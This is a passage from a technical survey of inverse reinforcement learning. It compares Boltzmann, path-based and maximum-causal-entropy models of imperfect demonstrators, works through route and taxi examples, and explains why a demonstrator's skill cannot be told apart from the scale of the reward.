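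### Why chance requires causal entropy

The derivation so far assumes that the demonstrator controls which path occurs. When an action can have several outcomes, the path also depends on chance. To account for this, the 2008 paper multiplies exp(θ·f) by the transition probabilities along the path, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, restricts the plain exponential formula to deterministic environments.

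Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example called RiskyPath. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route or try a shortcut, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The shortcut has an expected reward of −49.5. But without discounting, the path model gives the safe path a weight of e, the successful shortcut a weight of e/2 and the failed shortcut a weight of almost zero, so the agent takes the shortcut one time in three.

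More skill doesn't help. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, to represent a demonstrator ten times as skilled, the first two weights become e¹⁰ and e¹⁰/2, and the shortcut still gets a third of the probability. A discount factor of 0.9 makes the results worse, because the safe route reaches the goal one step later and its reward is discounted more. Multiplying the rewards by 50 then makes the odds 74 to 1 in favour of the shortcut, as though a highly skilled demonstrator could choose whether the shortcut succeeds.

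The cause is visible in the backward pass. For an uncertain action, the path model averages Z over the possible next states and then takes the logarithm:

log Z_a = θ·f + log E[Z_s′].

A large Z in one lucky state dominates that average. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues derive a recursion that takes the logarithm first:

log Z_a = θ·f + E[log Z_s′].

In RiskyPath, the shortcut now has a value of −49.5, compared with 1 for the safe route. Without discounting, the agent takes the shortcut about once in 10²² attempts.

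They obtain this recursion by maximising a different entropy. The entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, each measured given what the demonstrator knows at that moment:

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1}).

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means an action cannot depend on future information. When every transition is deterministic, the environment contributes no entropy, and the maximum-entropy and maximum-causal-entropy models are the same.

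Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) derive the path model for uncertain transitions more rigorously in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let q(ζ) be the product of the transition probabilities along a path ζ. The path model is the distribution P that matches the features and otherwise stays as close as possible to q, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ P log(P/q). P need not be a distribution that a demonstrator could achieve, so it can make lucky transitions more frequent than they really are. If we also require the transitions to keep their true probabilities, this divergence equals minus the causal entropy, and minimising it gives the 2010 model.

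Snoswell and colleagues also prove that the passes in the 2008 algorithm can compute the wrong averages for the path model. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass computes equally frequent visits to all states, whereas the path model puts more probability on the rewarding ones. Any real agent in such a world would visit all states equally often, so the path model is wrong here as well as the algorithm.

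Computing the averages correctly still improved the fit considerably. On FrozenLake, a small grid of slippery ice, Snoswell and colleagues learned rewards from 50 demonstrations by an optimal agent and measured how much value a planner lost by using the learned reward. The loss was 55 with their exact algorithm and 634 with the 2008 algorithm. The exact algorithm's loss did not reach zero even with more demonstrations, which they attributed to the optimal agent reaching the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When they removed the failed episodes, the loss fell to zero. This would be expected of a model that treats outcomes as partly chosen, because it would treat an expert's bad luck as evidence about the expert's aims.

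### Writing skill as β

The maximum causal entropy model also describes a demonstrator with a goal. In this description, the demonstrator maximises

E[ Σ_t γᵗ ( r_t + (1/β) H(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

which is the usual discounted reward plus a bonus for the entropy of each choice. A small β makes the bonus large compared with the reward, and as β goes to infinity the bonus vanishes.

Consider a single state in which each action a has value Q(a). The demonstrator chooses probabilities m(a) to maximise Σ m(a)Q(a) + (1/β)H(m), and the calculation used above for paths gives m(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)). The maximum itself equals (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a)). Applying this to every state in turn gives the soft Bellman equations:

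Q_soft(s, a) = E[ r + γ V_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

π(a | s) = exp( β [ Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s) ] ).

Soft value iteration solves these equations. Q_soft, the soft action value, is the expected reward plus entropy bonus from taking an action and then following the maximum causal entropy policy. V_soft is the smoothed maximum of Q_soft over actions.

For the driver with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the junction has a soft value of −0.87, which is higher than the reward of −1 for the best road onward. The driver sometimes turns into town, which lowers the average reward from the junction to −1.24, but the bonus for randomness adds 0.37. From home, the highway is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × (−0.87) = −1.79 and the river road is worth −2.9, so the driver takes the highway 75% of the time.

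*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that maximising ordinary reward under a limit on how far the policy may depart from random choice produces the same behaviour as adding the bonus, so the bonus need not mean that people enjoy being unpredictable. β then reflects the size of that limit. For two roads that differ in value by 1, the greatest possible departure is 0.69, measured by the same divergence as above; a driver with β = 1 departs by 0.11 and one with β = 3 by 0.50. The 2010 paper gives another justification, based on the observer's predictions. Among predictions that use only the average features and the known transitions, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happens.

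*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the 2010 model nearly isomorphic to the dynamic discrete choice models that economists fit to people's decisions over time.

Many papers introduce an entropy weight and then drop it from the notation. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) sets it to 1 "without loss of generality", which is correct if the reward can have any scale, but the scale of the reward then also reflects the demonstrator's skill. An explicit β is more useful when demonstrators differ in skill. A baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes that all demonstrators have the same reward and fixes a β for each in advance, so that lower reliability is not mistaken for weaker preferences.

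### Matching the demonstrator or improving on them

A policy that matches the demonstrator's average features earns the demonstrator's average reward under the true weights θ*, because

θ*·E_π[f] = θ*·E_demonstrator[f].

The equality holds for every θ*, so the observer gets this guarantee even if the learned weights are wrong. The guarantee requires a reward that is linear in the measured features. Suppose the driver who averages 23 minutes alternates between the direct route and the river road, and never enters the town centre because of the traffic. If the observer measured only minutes, the fitted policy matches the driver's average time but goes through town on 5% of mornings, so it does not match the driver's satisfaction. Gleave and Toyer add that replacing the weighted sum with a neural network removes the feature-matching justification, although the method still seems to work well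 in practice.

The guarantee also limits what imitation can achieve. The driver's 23 minutes are three more than necessary, and the fitted policy also takes three minutes too long on average, because the fit requires it to match the driver's average.

To do better, the observer can keep the learned reward and plan with a higher β. Tripling β in the driver's case cuts the average trip to 20.2 minutes, compared with 20 for a perfect planner. But the guarantee covers only the fitted policy. Once the observer raises β, the policy's features no longer match the demonstrator's, and the result depends on whether the learned reward is right.

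Ziebart and colleagues tested this step in 2010 with a simulated helicopter. They took an optimal controller for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. From these flights they learned a cost function, the negative of a reward, and built the optimal controller for it. This controller did better than the recorded flights under the original cost function, while one trained with an earlier margin-based method performed poorly.

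The costs are quadratic and the helicopter's dynamics are linear, so the fitted policy is the optimal controller for the learned cost plus random noise centred on zero. Removing the noise can only reduce the average squared deviations, which also reduces any quadratic cost of the kind assumed. The improvement in this setting therefore does not depend on recovering the exact cost.

People's errors need not centre on the best action. A driver who cares only about time might wrongly believe that the direct route is usually jammed, and so take the river road on six mornings in ten and the direct route on the other four, averaging 26 minutes a trip. A policy fitted to these trips takes the two routes in the same proportions and has the same average, as guaranteed. But the learned reward is higher for the river road by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the observer treats the direct trips as mistakes and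 plans with ten times the β, the new policy takes the river road on 98% of mornings and averages 29.8 minutes.

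## What counts as a mistake in each model

An observer who raises β to improve on a demonstrator treats the demonstrator's lower-valued choices as mistakes. Which choices count as lower-valued depends on the value that β multiplies, which is Q* in the Boltzmann model and the soft action value in the maximum causal entropy model. These two values can rank the same actions in opposite orders.

### The behavioural model and the inference

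Every method in the last two sections combines a behavioural model with an inference, which can return a posterior or a single best estimate. "Bayesian" describes the inference and "maximum entropy" describes the behavioural model, so a method can be both. Each combination has a published example:

| Behavioural model | Posterior | One best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk | Choi and Kim's MAP method |
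| Path | Ziebart and colleagues, for a driver's destination | Ziebart and colleagues, for the feature weights |
| Causal entropy | Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler | The baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* |

The posterior for the path model covers only part of the reward. Ziebart and colleagues fixed the feature weights at their best estimate and applied Bayes' theorem to a mid-trip driver's unknown destination. The posterior probability of a destination is proportional to its prior probability times Z for reaching it from the driver's present position, divided by Z for reaching it from the start of the trip. A driver who has gone a long way west is therefore unlikely to be heading for a destination in the east.

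Changing the inference method does not correct a wrong behavioural model. A posterior measures uncertainty about the reward on the assumption that the model is right, so it can be narrow and still centre on the wrong reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove their results for behavioural models, so the results apply to any algorithm built on the same model.

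### Three equally good routes

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driver who can go from A to B by three routes that earn the same reward. Route 3 leaves A by its own road, while routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and split later. The path model gives each route a probability of one third because their rewards are equal. In the Boltzmann model, the driver at A chooses between two roads of equal value and takes each half the time, so route 3 gets 50% and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The Boltzmann probabilities change on the return trip because the roads then branch in a different order.

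A route in the Boltzmann model competes only with the alternatives at each junction, so a route through a part of the map with many branches gets less probability, and the best route may not be the most likely one. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from research on models that label sequences. Suppose routes 1 and 2 share a first turn that route 3 doesn't take, and each is better than route 3 by 0.3. At β = 1, the Boltzmann driver takes route 3 on 43% of trips and each of the better routes on 29%. In the path model, the driver takes route 3 on 27% of trips and each of the better routes on 36%.

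When a driver has no preference among the routes, an observer with the wrong model infers one from the layout of the roads. If the driver takes all three routes equally often, the shared road gets two thirds of the trips, and a Boltzmann observer with β = 1 concludes that this road leads to something better by ln 2, or 0.69. If the driver instead takes route 3 half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time, an observer with the path model concludes that route 3 is better by the same amount.

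The path model's equal split is not always more realistic. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in the last block, a person might well think of them as one route and take it half the time. The path model's softmax counts near-duplicate routes separately, as with the two carriageways of the highway. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an extreme example in which ten of a language model's eleven equally good replies are paraphrases of one another and together get 91% of the probability.

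### A fork with five options

The models differ more when one choice leaves the demonstrator with more options than another. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions, with no discounting. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The second gives no reward and leads to a state with five actions, each of which ends the task with no reward. In the Boltzmann model, the first two actions have Q* values of 1 and 0, so at β = 1 the demonstrator takes the rewarded action 73% of the time.

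In the causal entropy model, the state with five actions has a soft value of ln(5e⁰) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. This exceeds the paying action's value of 1, so the demonstrator takes the paying action only e/(e + 5) ≈ 35% of the time. The other 65% of choices would count as mistakes in the Boltzmann model, but in the causal entropy model they select the action with the higher soft value.

Here the wrong model can reverse the inferred preference. If a causal entropy demonstrator takes the rewarded action 35% of the time, a Boltzmann observer infers that it is worth 0.61 less than the alternative, when it is worth 1 more. If a Boltzmann demonstrator takes it 73% of the time, a causal entropy observer infers that it is worth 2.61 more, because under that model the preference must also outweigh the attraction of the alternative's five options.

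The error in the inferred difference is (ln 5)/β. It falls to 0.54 at β = 3 and 0.16 at β = 10, so the choice of model matters most for unskilled demonstrators. How the observer lists the actions also matters. If the five actions are one action under five names, merging them raises the causal entropy demonstrator's share of good choices from 35% to 73% but doesn't change the Boltzmann demonstrator's first choice.

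The nested logit, a model from economics, can give results between these two. It groups similar actions and uses one skill parameter for choosing a group and another for choosing within it. Pitis recommends it for near-duplicate options. In the fork, with the first parameter fixed at 1, the demonstrator takes the rewarded action 35% of the time if the second is also 1, as in the causal entropy model. The share rises to 61% if the second is 3, and approaches the Boltzmann model's 73% as the second goes to infinity, because that model uses Q*, which assumes perfect later choices.

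### Why might open options have value?

Pitis describes the entropy bonus as an option premium, the value of choosing an action instead of having it imposed. A lottery that picks one of the five worthless actions has a value of 0. A demonstrator who picks one at random gets the same outcomes, but the state has a soft value of 1.61 because the demonstrator could have chosen differently.

Pitis also proves that certain consistency conditions require both the softmax rule and the entropy bonus. One condition is that the probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value removing it would lose. With five equal actions at β = 1, each has a probability of 20%, and removing one lowers the soft value by ln(5/4), or 0.22. Without the bonus, removing one of several equal actions loses no value, whether its probability is 50% in a set of two or 20% in a set of five, so the loss can't determine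 the probability. Pitis calls this condition a strong assumption. He offers the conditions as rules for designing agents, so the theorem is not evidence that human demonstrators value keeping their options open.

Economists derive the same equations for people who never make mistakes. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each action has an extra reward that varies between occasions and that only the person can see. The person always takes the action with the highest total. If the extra rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a standard distribution for extreme values) with mean zero and scale 1/β, the person's choice probabilities exactly match those of the causal entropy model. The 1.61 is then reward the person actually receives, because the largest of five such draws averages ln 5 ≈ 1.61 at β = 1.

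On this account, a low β reflects reward that the observer cannot see, not a lack of skill. Raising β to remove the apparent errors could therefore harm the person. In the fork, the person receives an average reward of 2.04, including the hidden rewards. If an assistant always chose the action with the higher visible reward for them, they would receive only 1.

According to the same survey, people are unlikely to care about the entropy of their own behaviour. It mentions that entropy could instead represent the effort of finding out which option is best, based on work by Matejka and McKay. Their result covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would require modelling how people learn from one choice to the next.

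### A walk beside a cliff

A third planner also chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), but its Q is the ordinary reward it expects given its own future errors, with no entropy bonus. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) calls such a policy self-consistent. This planner behaves like the Boltzmann planner at the fork, because no choice among five worthless actions can be an error. The two can behave differently near a cliff, where a later error would reduce the reward.

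Suppose a walker can reach a hut by an inland lane, which costs 1 and offers no further choices, or by a free path along a cliff edge. The edge path has five steps. At each, the walker either continues or steps off, which costs 10 and ends the walk. With β = 0.3 and no discounting, the three planners behave as follows:

| Planner | Value it assigns to the edge path | Chance of taking it | Chance of falling once on it |
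|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0 | 57% | 22% |
| Causal entropy | 0.74 | 63% | 20% |
| Self-consistent Boltzmann | −2.86 | 36% | 29% |

The Boltzmann walker prefers the edge because it plans as though it will never slip. Its actual expected reward there is −2.2, so the lane, at −1, would be better. The causal entropy walker's expected reward on the edge is −2.0, but the entropy bonus adds 2.7, so even the option of stepping off the cliff adds to the path's value. Only the self-consistent walker usually takes the lane. When it does take the edge path, it falls more often than the others, because expecting later slips lowers the value it places on continuing, which makes a fall now seem less bad by comparison.

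A Boltzmann observer who knows β and the costs, and watches the self-consistent walker's choices at the start, would have to explain those choices as a preference for the lane worth about 2.9. The walker has no such preference and is only allowing for its own clumsiness.

But if the penalty for a fall is 100 instead of 10, even this planner is no more cautious than the others, and all three walkers take the edge 57% of the time. The softmax rule makes errors with very large penalties so rare that the walker has no reason to plan for them. A person who stumbled on 5% of steps regardless of the drop would expect to lose 2.3 with the smaller penalty and 23 with the larger one, and would be more careful in the second case. The difference between the walkers also disappears as skill increases, and at β = 1 with the original penalty, all three take the edge 73% of the time.

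SARSA is a parallel from reinforcement learning. It is a learning rule that estimates values from the actions the learner takes, including random ones. The textbook section *13.7 On-Policy Learning* gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where a random step could be dangerous even if the route is optimal. SARSA can therefore settle on a different route from Q-learning, which assumes the learner will take the best action at every later step.

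Self-consistent planning can also fail to give a definite prediction. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) presents a two-state problem with γ = 0.98 in which the planner's equations have two solutions over a range of β. At β = 16.55, SARSA with a Boltzmann policy kept moving between them. Two solutions can arise because a higher value for the better action makes errors rarer, which raises the average value further. With two actions, the average can rise by up to 1.10 times the increase in the better action's value, enough to outweigh a discount of 0.98.

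When there are two solutions, a reward and a β may not determine the probability of the observed behaviour. The cliff walk avoids this problem because the walker never returns to an earlier step. Cundy and Filan used self-consistent planning in Bayesian inference and noticed no problems from it. They tested their method on people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another, and predicted players' goals much better when the model included multi-step plans. This result supports modelling such plans, but it doesn't show whether the players expected their own slips.

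### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the Boltzmann and path models on taxi data in 2008. The data were 12 weeks of drivers' GPS traces, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, then used a fifth of the rest for training and 7,403 trips for testing. Each model learned one set of weights for all the drivers, covering 22 features such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. It then predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

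| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model did significantly better on every measure. Judging by the log probabilities, it made a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable as the Boltzmann model did. However, to save computation, the researchers considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes when fitting the path model. If they also used only that set to calculate its log probabilities, part of its advantage comes from giving no probability to bad routes. The paper is also inconsistent about whether these probabilities are for training trips or withheld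 ones.

The two Boltzmann rows help separate label bias in prediction from differences in the learned reward. The first row scores the model's most likely route, which label bias can distort. The second scores the lowest-cost route under the same learned weights. In the path model, the most likely route is also the lowest-cost one when transitions are deterministic, so the last two rows differ only in their weights. Changing how the Boltzmann model picks a route closes 0.44 of its 1.49-point gap with the path model in shared distance. The other 1.05 points come from the weights, either because the Boltzmann model describes the drivers less well or because the fitting stopped at a suboptimal local maximum of its likelihood.

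Better prediction is only indirect evidence of a more accurate reward. In the fork, the Boltzmann observer reproduced the causal entropy demonstrator's 35% exactly but got the preference backwards. The error would appear only if the situation changed. If four of the five worthless actions were removed, the demonstrator would take the paying action 73% of the time, but the observer would still predict 35%. The taxi test includes some variation of this kind because one set of weights has to explain trips to many destinations, so it provides some evidence that the path model's weights describe the drivers' trade-offs. However, the test trips came from the same drivers on the same roads, and the study had no independent measure of what the drivers wanted.

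How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate note that an imitator can use an inaccurate reward if it helps reproduce the behaviour, but learning a person's preferences requires an accurate one.

### Later tests on recorded routes

Later studies have not repeated the path model's clear lead. In Choi and Kim's experiment on San Francisco taxis, the fixed-β Bayesian method predicted routes better than maximum entropy. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared the models on a much larger scale, with 110 million training routes and 10 million validation routes in total. It used a single best estimate for both, so the comparison isolates the behavioural model better than one between a posterior and a point estimate would. These are the shares of routes in nine metropolitan areas that each model predicted exactly:

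| Form of the reward | Driving, Boltzmann | Driving, path | Two-wheelers, Boltzmann | Two-wheelers, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 45.24% | 45.21% | 49.33% | 49.14% |
| Separate parameter for each road segment | 49.00% | 49.22% | 53.75% | 54.01% |
| Neural network | 46.17% | 45.44% | 49.73% | 49.61% |
| Network plus segment parameters | 49.88% | 50.07% | 55.46% | 54.90% |

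The Boltzmann model is more accurate in five of the eight comparisons, but no difference exceeds 0.73 percentage points. The form of the reward matters much more, since adding the network and segment parameters improves accuracy by about five points or more under either model. Unlike in Pittsburgh, the Boltzmann model also gives the recorded routes a higher probability in five of the eight comparisons.

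The Google researchers also built a model between the two, called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. It uses soft values for a chosen number of steps, called the horizon, and assumes the best route after that. It is the Boltzmann model when the horizon is one step and the path model when the horizon is unlimited. In the fork, it would give 73% with a horizon of one and 35% with two or more.

With a horizon of ten steps, the hybrid produced its best routes and trained 70% faster than the path model. With the most detailed reward, it predicted 50.30% of driving routes and 55.64% of two-wheeler routes exactly. The researchers suggest that people may consider many routes over the next stretch of road and use a rougher plan beyond it. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because the hybrid beat the better of the two older models by only about 0.2 percentage points for both driving and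 two-wheeler routes, and the researchers counted differences as significant at p-values up to 0.122.

The data are also an imperfect record of preferences because the trips came from people using Google's navigation, so the routes reflect the app's recommendations as well as what the travellers wanted. The researchers acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't match users' true preferences. In Nottingham, map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which corrected the predicted route. That reward compensates for the map error and isn't evidence that travellers especially enjoyed driving through the gate.

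## Why skill and the size of the reward cannot be told apart

An observer with an accurate map and the right behavioural model can watch a driver for years and still not know how skilled the driver is. A driver who takes the better road four times in five may care a little about the difference between the roads and choose carefully, or care a lot and choose carelessly. Both explanations predict the same trips on every map.

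Amin and Singh list rescaling among the causes of ambiguity for flawless demonstrators, whose behaviour stays the same when the reward doubles. An imperfect demonstrator with a fixed β becomes more likely to choose the better action when the reward doubles, so an observer who knows β can work out the size of the reward. An observer who doesn't know β can't do this, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged, a problem called the scale confound.

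### The proof for both models

Multiply every reward by a positive constant k and divide β by k. In the Boltzmann model, the optimal action values satisfy Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max_b Q*(s′, b)]. Multiplying both sides by k gives

kQ*(s, a) = E[ kr + γ · max_b kQ*(s′, b) ],

since a positive factor doesn't change which action has the largest value. This is the equation for the optimal values under the reward kr. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the new values are kQ*. The softmax rule multiplies them by the new skill parameter, and (β/k) · kQ* = βQ*. Every action keeps its old probability.

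In the maximum causal entropy model, scaling the rewards alone does not scale the soft values by the same factor. With β = 1, the junction on the driver's route has a soft value of −0.87. Doubling the rewards changes it to −1.98, which is more than double, because the entropy bonus has not grown with the rewards. If β is also halved to 0.5, the soft value exactly doubles, to −1.75 after rounding.

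To prove this in general, suppose Q_soft and V_soft solve the soft Bellman equations for r and β. With reward kr and skill β/k, the values kQ_soft and kV_soft solve the new equations, because

(k/β) log Σ_b exp( (β/k) · kQ_soft(s, b) ) = k · (1/β) log Σ_b exp( βQ_soft(s, b) ) = kV_soft(s).

The probability of an action is then exp((β/k)[kQ_soft − kV_soft]), and k cancels again. A shorter proof uses the demonstrator's objective, which is the expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy. Multiplying both r and 1/β by k multiplies the whole objective by k, so the same policy still maximises it.

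In both models, behaviour therefore depends only on β times the reward. This holds in any environment, so watching the same demonstrator in new environments cannot separate β from the size of the reward.

Behaviour can still show how parts of the reward compare, such as how many minutes of delay the driver would accept to avoid a left turn. Those ratios are enough to plan perfectly for the driver. The absolute size matters for tasks such as weighing the driver's reward against someone else's or deciding whether the driver needs help choosing roads.

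### Eighty good choices in a hundred

Suppose a driver takes the better of two roads on 80 mornings out of 100. The log-odds are ln(80/20) = 1.39, so the best estimate of βd is 1.39, where β is the driver's skill and d is the difference in value between the roads. The record is equally probable with β = 0.5 and d = 2.77, β = 1 and d = 1.39, or β = 3 and d = 0.46. The same is true of any other pair with this product, so the driver's choices alone can't determine which pair is correct.

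Priors can give the observer a reason to favor some combinations of β and d over others. For example, the observer might give β and d independent log-normal priors, each with a median of 1 and 95% of its probability between 0.26 and 3.9.

| Record | 95% range for βd | 95% range for β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 to 6.8 | 0.26 to 3.9 |
| 80 good choices in 100 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0.43 to 3.1 |
| 8,000 good choices in 10,000 | 1.3 to 1.4 | 0.45 to 3.1 |

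The first 100 choices narrow the range for β somewhat, because they rule out pairs in which β and d are both large or both small. The next 9,900 narrow the range for the product about tenfold but barely narrow the range for β. The range for d is the same as for β because their priors are identical.

With unlimited data, this observer's median estimates are β = 1.2 and d = 1.2. A second observer has the same priors except that the median for β is 3, and so expects βd to be about 3. On finding that it is 1.39, the second observer reduces both factors by the same proportion, to β = 2.0 and d = 0.68. If the second observer were more confident about β, with half the spread on a logarithmic scale, the estimates would be 2.6 and 0.54. On that scale, the correction to each factor is proportional to the variance of its prior. The two observers make the same predictions about every future choice, but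 more data will not bring their estimates of skill together.

Most Bayesian methods fix β in advance. This is the extreme case, in which only the reward's size can adjust to fit the demonstrations. Giving β a prior, as Choi and Kim do, also picks a point on the curve of β values and reward sizes that fit equally well.

### How economists set the scale

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a common response to ambiguous rewards is to add constraints or assumptions until only one reward fits. Economists who study choices between products or routes usually do this by setting β to 1.

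In their logit model, a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its measured attributes plus a hidden Gumbel term, as in the dynamic models above. The variance of that term is π²/(6β²), so setting the scale β to 1 fixes the variance at about 1.64. Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model* that the data determine only the products of the scale and the attribute weights. He also warns that the scale still exists, which is easy to forget when applying a fitted model somewhere new. If unmeasured factors matter more in the new setting and β halves, a road that drivers chose 80% of the time will get only 67% of the trips, even though their preferences haven't changed.

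Utility also has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to the utility of every option changes no choices. SAS's statistical software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* calls this problem location shift, and calls the corresponding problem with utility's scale scale shift. For sequences of decisions, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) removes a similar additive ambiguity by fixing an average of the reward in each state, for example by setting the reward of one reference action.

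Knowing the value of one option does not determine β. Suppose the observer knows that the river road is worth −2.9 and sees the driver take the highway 80% of the time. The highway could be worth −1.51 with β = 1, or −2.44 with β = 3. Some highway value fits for any β, so the observer needs to know the difference in value between the two roads.

A price can provide that difference. Bierlaire (2025), in *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, fits a Bayesian model to 6,768 choices between a car, a train and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed rail system. He fixes the weight on cost at −1, so utility is measured in money, and estimates the scale from the data. The estimated scale is 1.49 for one group of travellers and 0.36 for everyone else. If two options differ by one unit of cost and are otherwise equally attractive, the model predicts that 82% of the first group and 59% of the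 others will choose the cheaper one.

The model gives cost the same weight in both groups, so treating the scale as skill assumes that a franc matters equally to everyone. Under that assumption, the first group is about four times as skilled. But the same choices would also be consistent with equal skill if the first group cared four times as much about money, time and everything else in the model.

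Economists can often avoid the problem because the quantity they want is a ratio. A traveller's willingness to pay for a shorter trip is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost, so β cancels. The problem returns when they try to measure how β varies between people. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) give each person's utility a separate scale and show that, because utility has no units, that person's weights can absorb the scale. People with a higher scale then have larger weights on everything, so the weights are correlated across people.

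Tastes can also produce correlated weights. Hess and Train give an example of people buying efficient appliances, whose weights on rebates and on attractive loans have a correlation of 0.3. Some buyers may like all financial incentives, and others may dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates. Differences in scale would also affect the correlation, and the researcher sees only the combined result. A popular model with a single parameter for correlation attributes all of it to scale. Hess and Train conclude that many papers have wrongly claimed to measure differences in scale this way. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, use data from two choice experiments to show that reported parameters vary with arbitrary normalisation decisions.

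### Calibrating on a task with a known reward

An observer can also measure β separately, on a task where the reward is known. Suppose the observer pays the driver one unit for each correct answer in a route-planning quiz with two options per question, and the driver gets 80% right. If the driver cares only about the money, d is 1 and β is 1.39. The same driver takes the highway on 73% of ordinary mornings, which gives βd = 0.99, so the highway is better by 0.99/1.39 = 0.72 units of money.

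Asking more quiz questions narrows the range for β, but this method assumes that the driver is equally skilled at both tasks. If β is only half as large on the road as in the quiz, the true difference is 1.43, and the error cannot be detected by asking more quiz questions.

Knowing the reward is also not enough to measure skill if the demonstrator has false beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players that assumes the server wants only to win the game, and uses this known reward to infer what servers believe about their chances with each serve direction. To measure β from the same matches, an observer would have to assume those beliefs were correct, since a server could choose a worse serve because of a false belief or choose poorly despite a correct one.

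### Fixing the length of the reward

When no price or calibration task is available, researchers often fix the size of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, they can require the vector of weights to have length 1. Behaviour determines β times the weights, so β is the length of that product. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) proves that this gives a unique answer if a centring step has removed the additive ambiguity and the demonstrator does not choose uniformly at random in every state.

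The answer is unique only for a given definition of length. Suppose the fitted product is −1.2 for every ten minutes of delay and 0.9 for every kilometre of scenery. Its Euclidean length is 1.5, so β = 1.5. If length instead means the sum of the absolute weights, β = 2.1. Measuring delay in units of twenty minutes doubles the first weight, which gives a Euclidean length of 2.6 and so β = 2.6. The driver's behaviour is the same in all three cases.

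Fixing the length of the weight vector also assumes that everyone cares equally about the task as a whole. A driver with a flight to catch has more at stake than usual, so their weights are larger and they make fewer mistakes. An observer who fixes the length would wrongly attribute the improvement to greater skill.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, infer rewards and skill from competitive games by fixing the length of the unknown weight vector θ. The payoffs are a sum of known features weighted by θ, and the two players have directly opposed interests. Both players have the same β and are in a quantal response equilibrium, where each applies the softmax rule to the payoffs expected against the other's actual mixture of actions.

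The log-odds of pairs of actions give a set of linear equations for βθ, which the researchers solve by least squares. They divide the length of the solution by the assumed length of θ to get β. They prove that, when the length of θ is known, behaviour determines both β and θ if and only if the equations determine every weight and the players do not choose uniformly at random.

In their main comparison, the players had ten actions each, θ had five components and a length of 1, and the true β was 0.5. Each method received 10,000 observations, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 trials.

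| β used by the method | Error in θ |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with the length of θ known | 0.124 |
| 0.5, the correct value | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 0.25 | 1.045 |

The errors in the last two rows are almost entirely errors of scale, and the relative importance of the features is nearly right in both, although Virk and colleagues present the results as evidence that estimating β is necessary. Assuming β = 1 when it is 0.5 halves the estimated vector, and halving a vector of length 1 creates an error of 0.5. Assuming β = 0.25 doubles the vector, which creates an error of 1.

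The new method avoids these errors because it uses the true length instead of the true β. It even does slightly better than the method with the correct β, because knowing the length removes sampling error in one of the five dimensions. If the error were spread evenly over the dimensions, this would reduce the error from 0.140 to 0.125, close to the reported 0.124.

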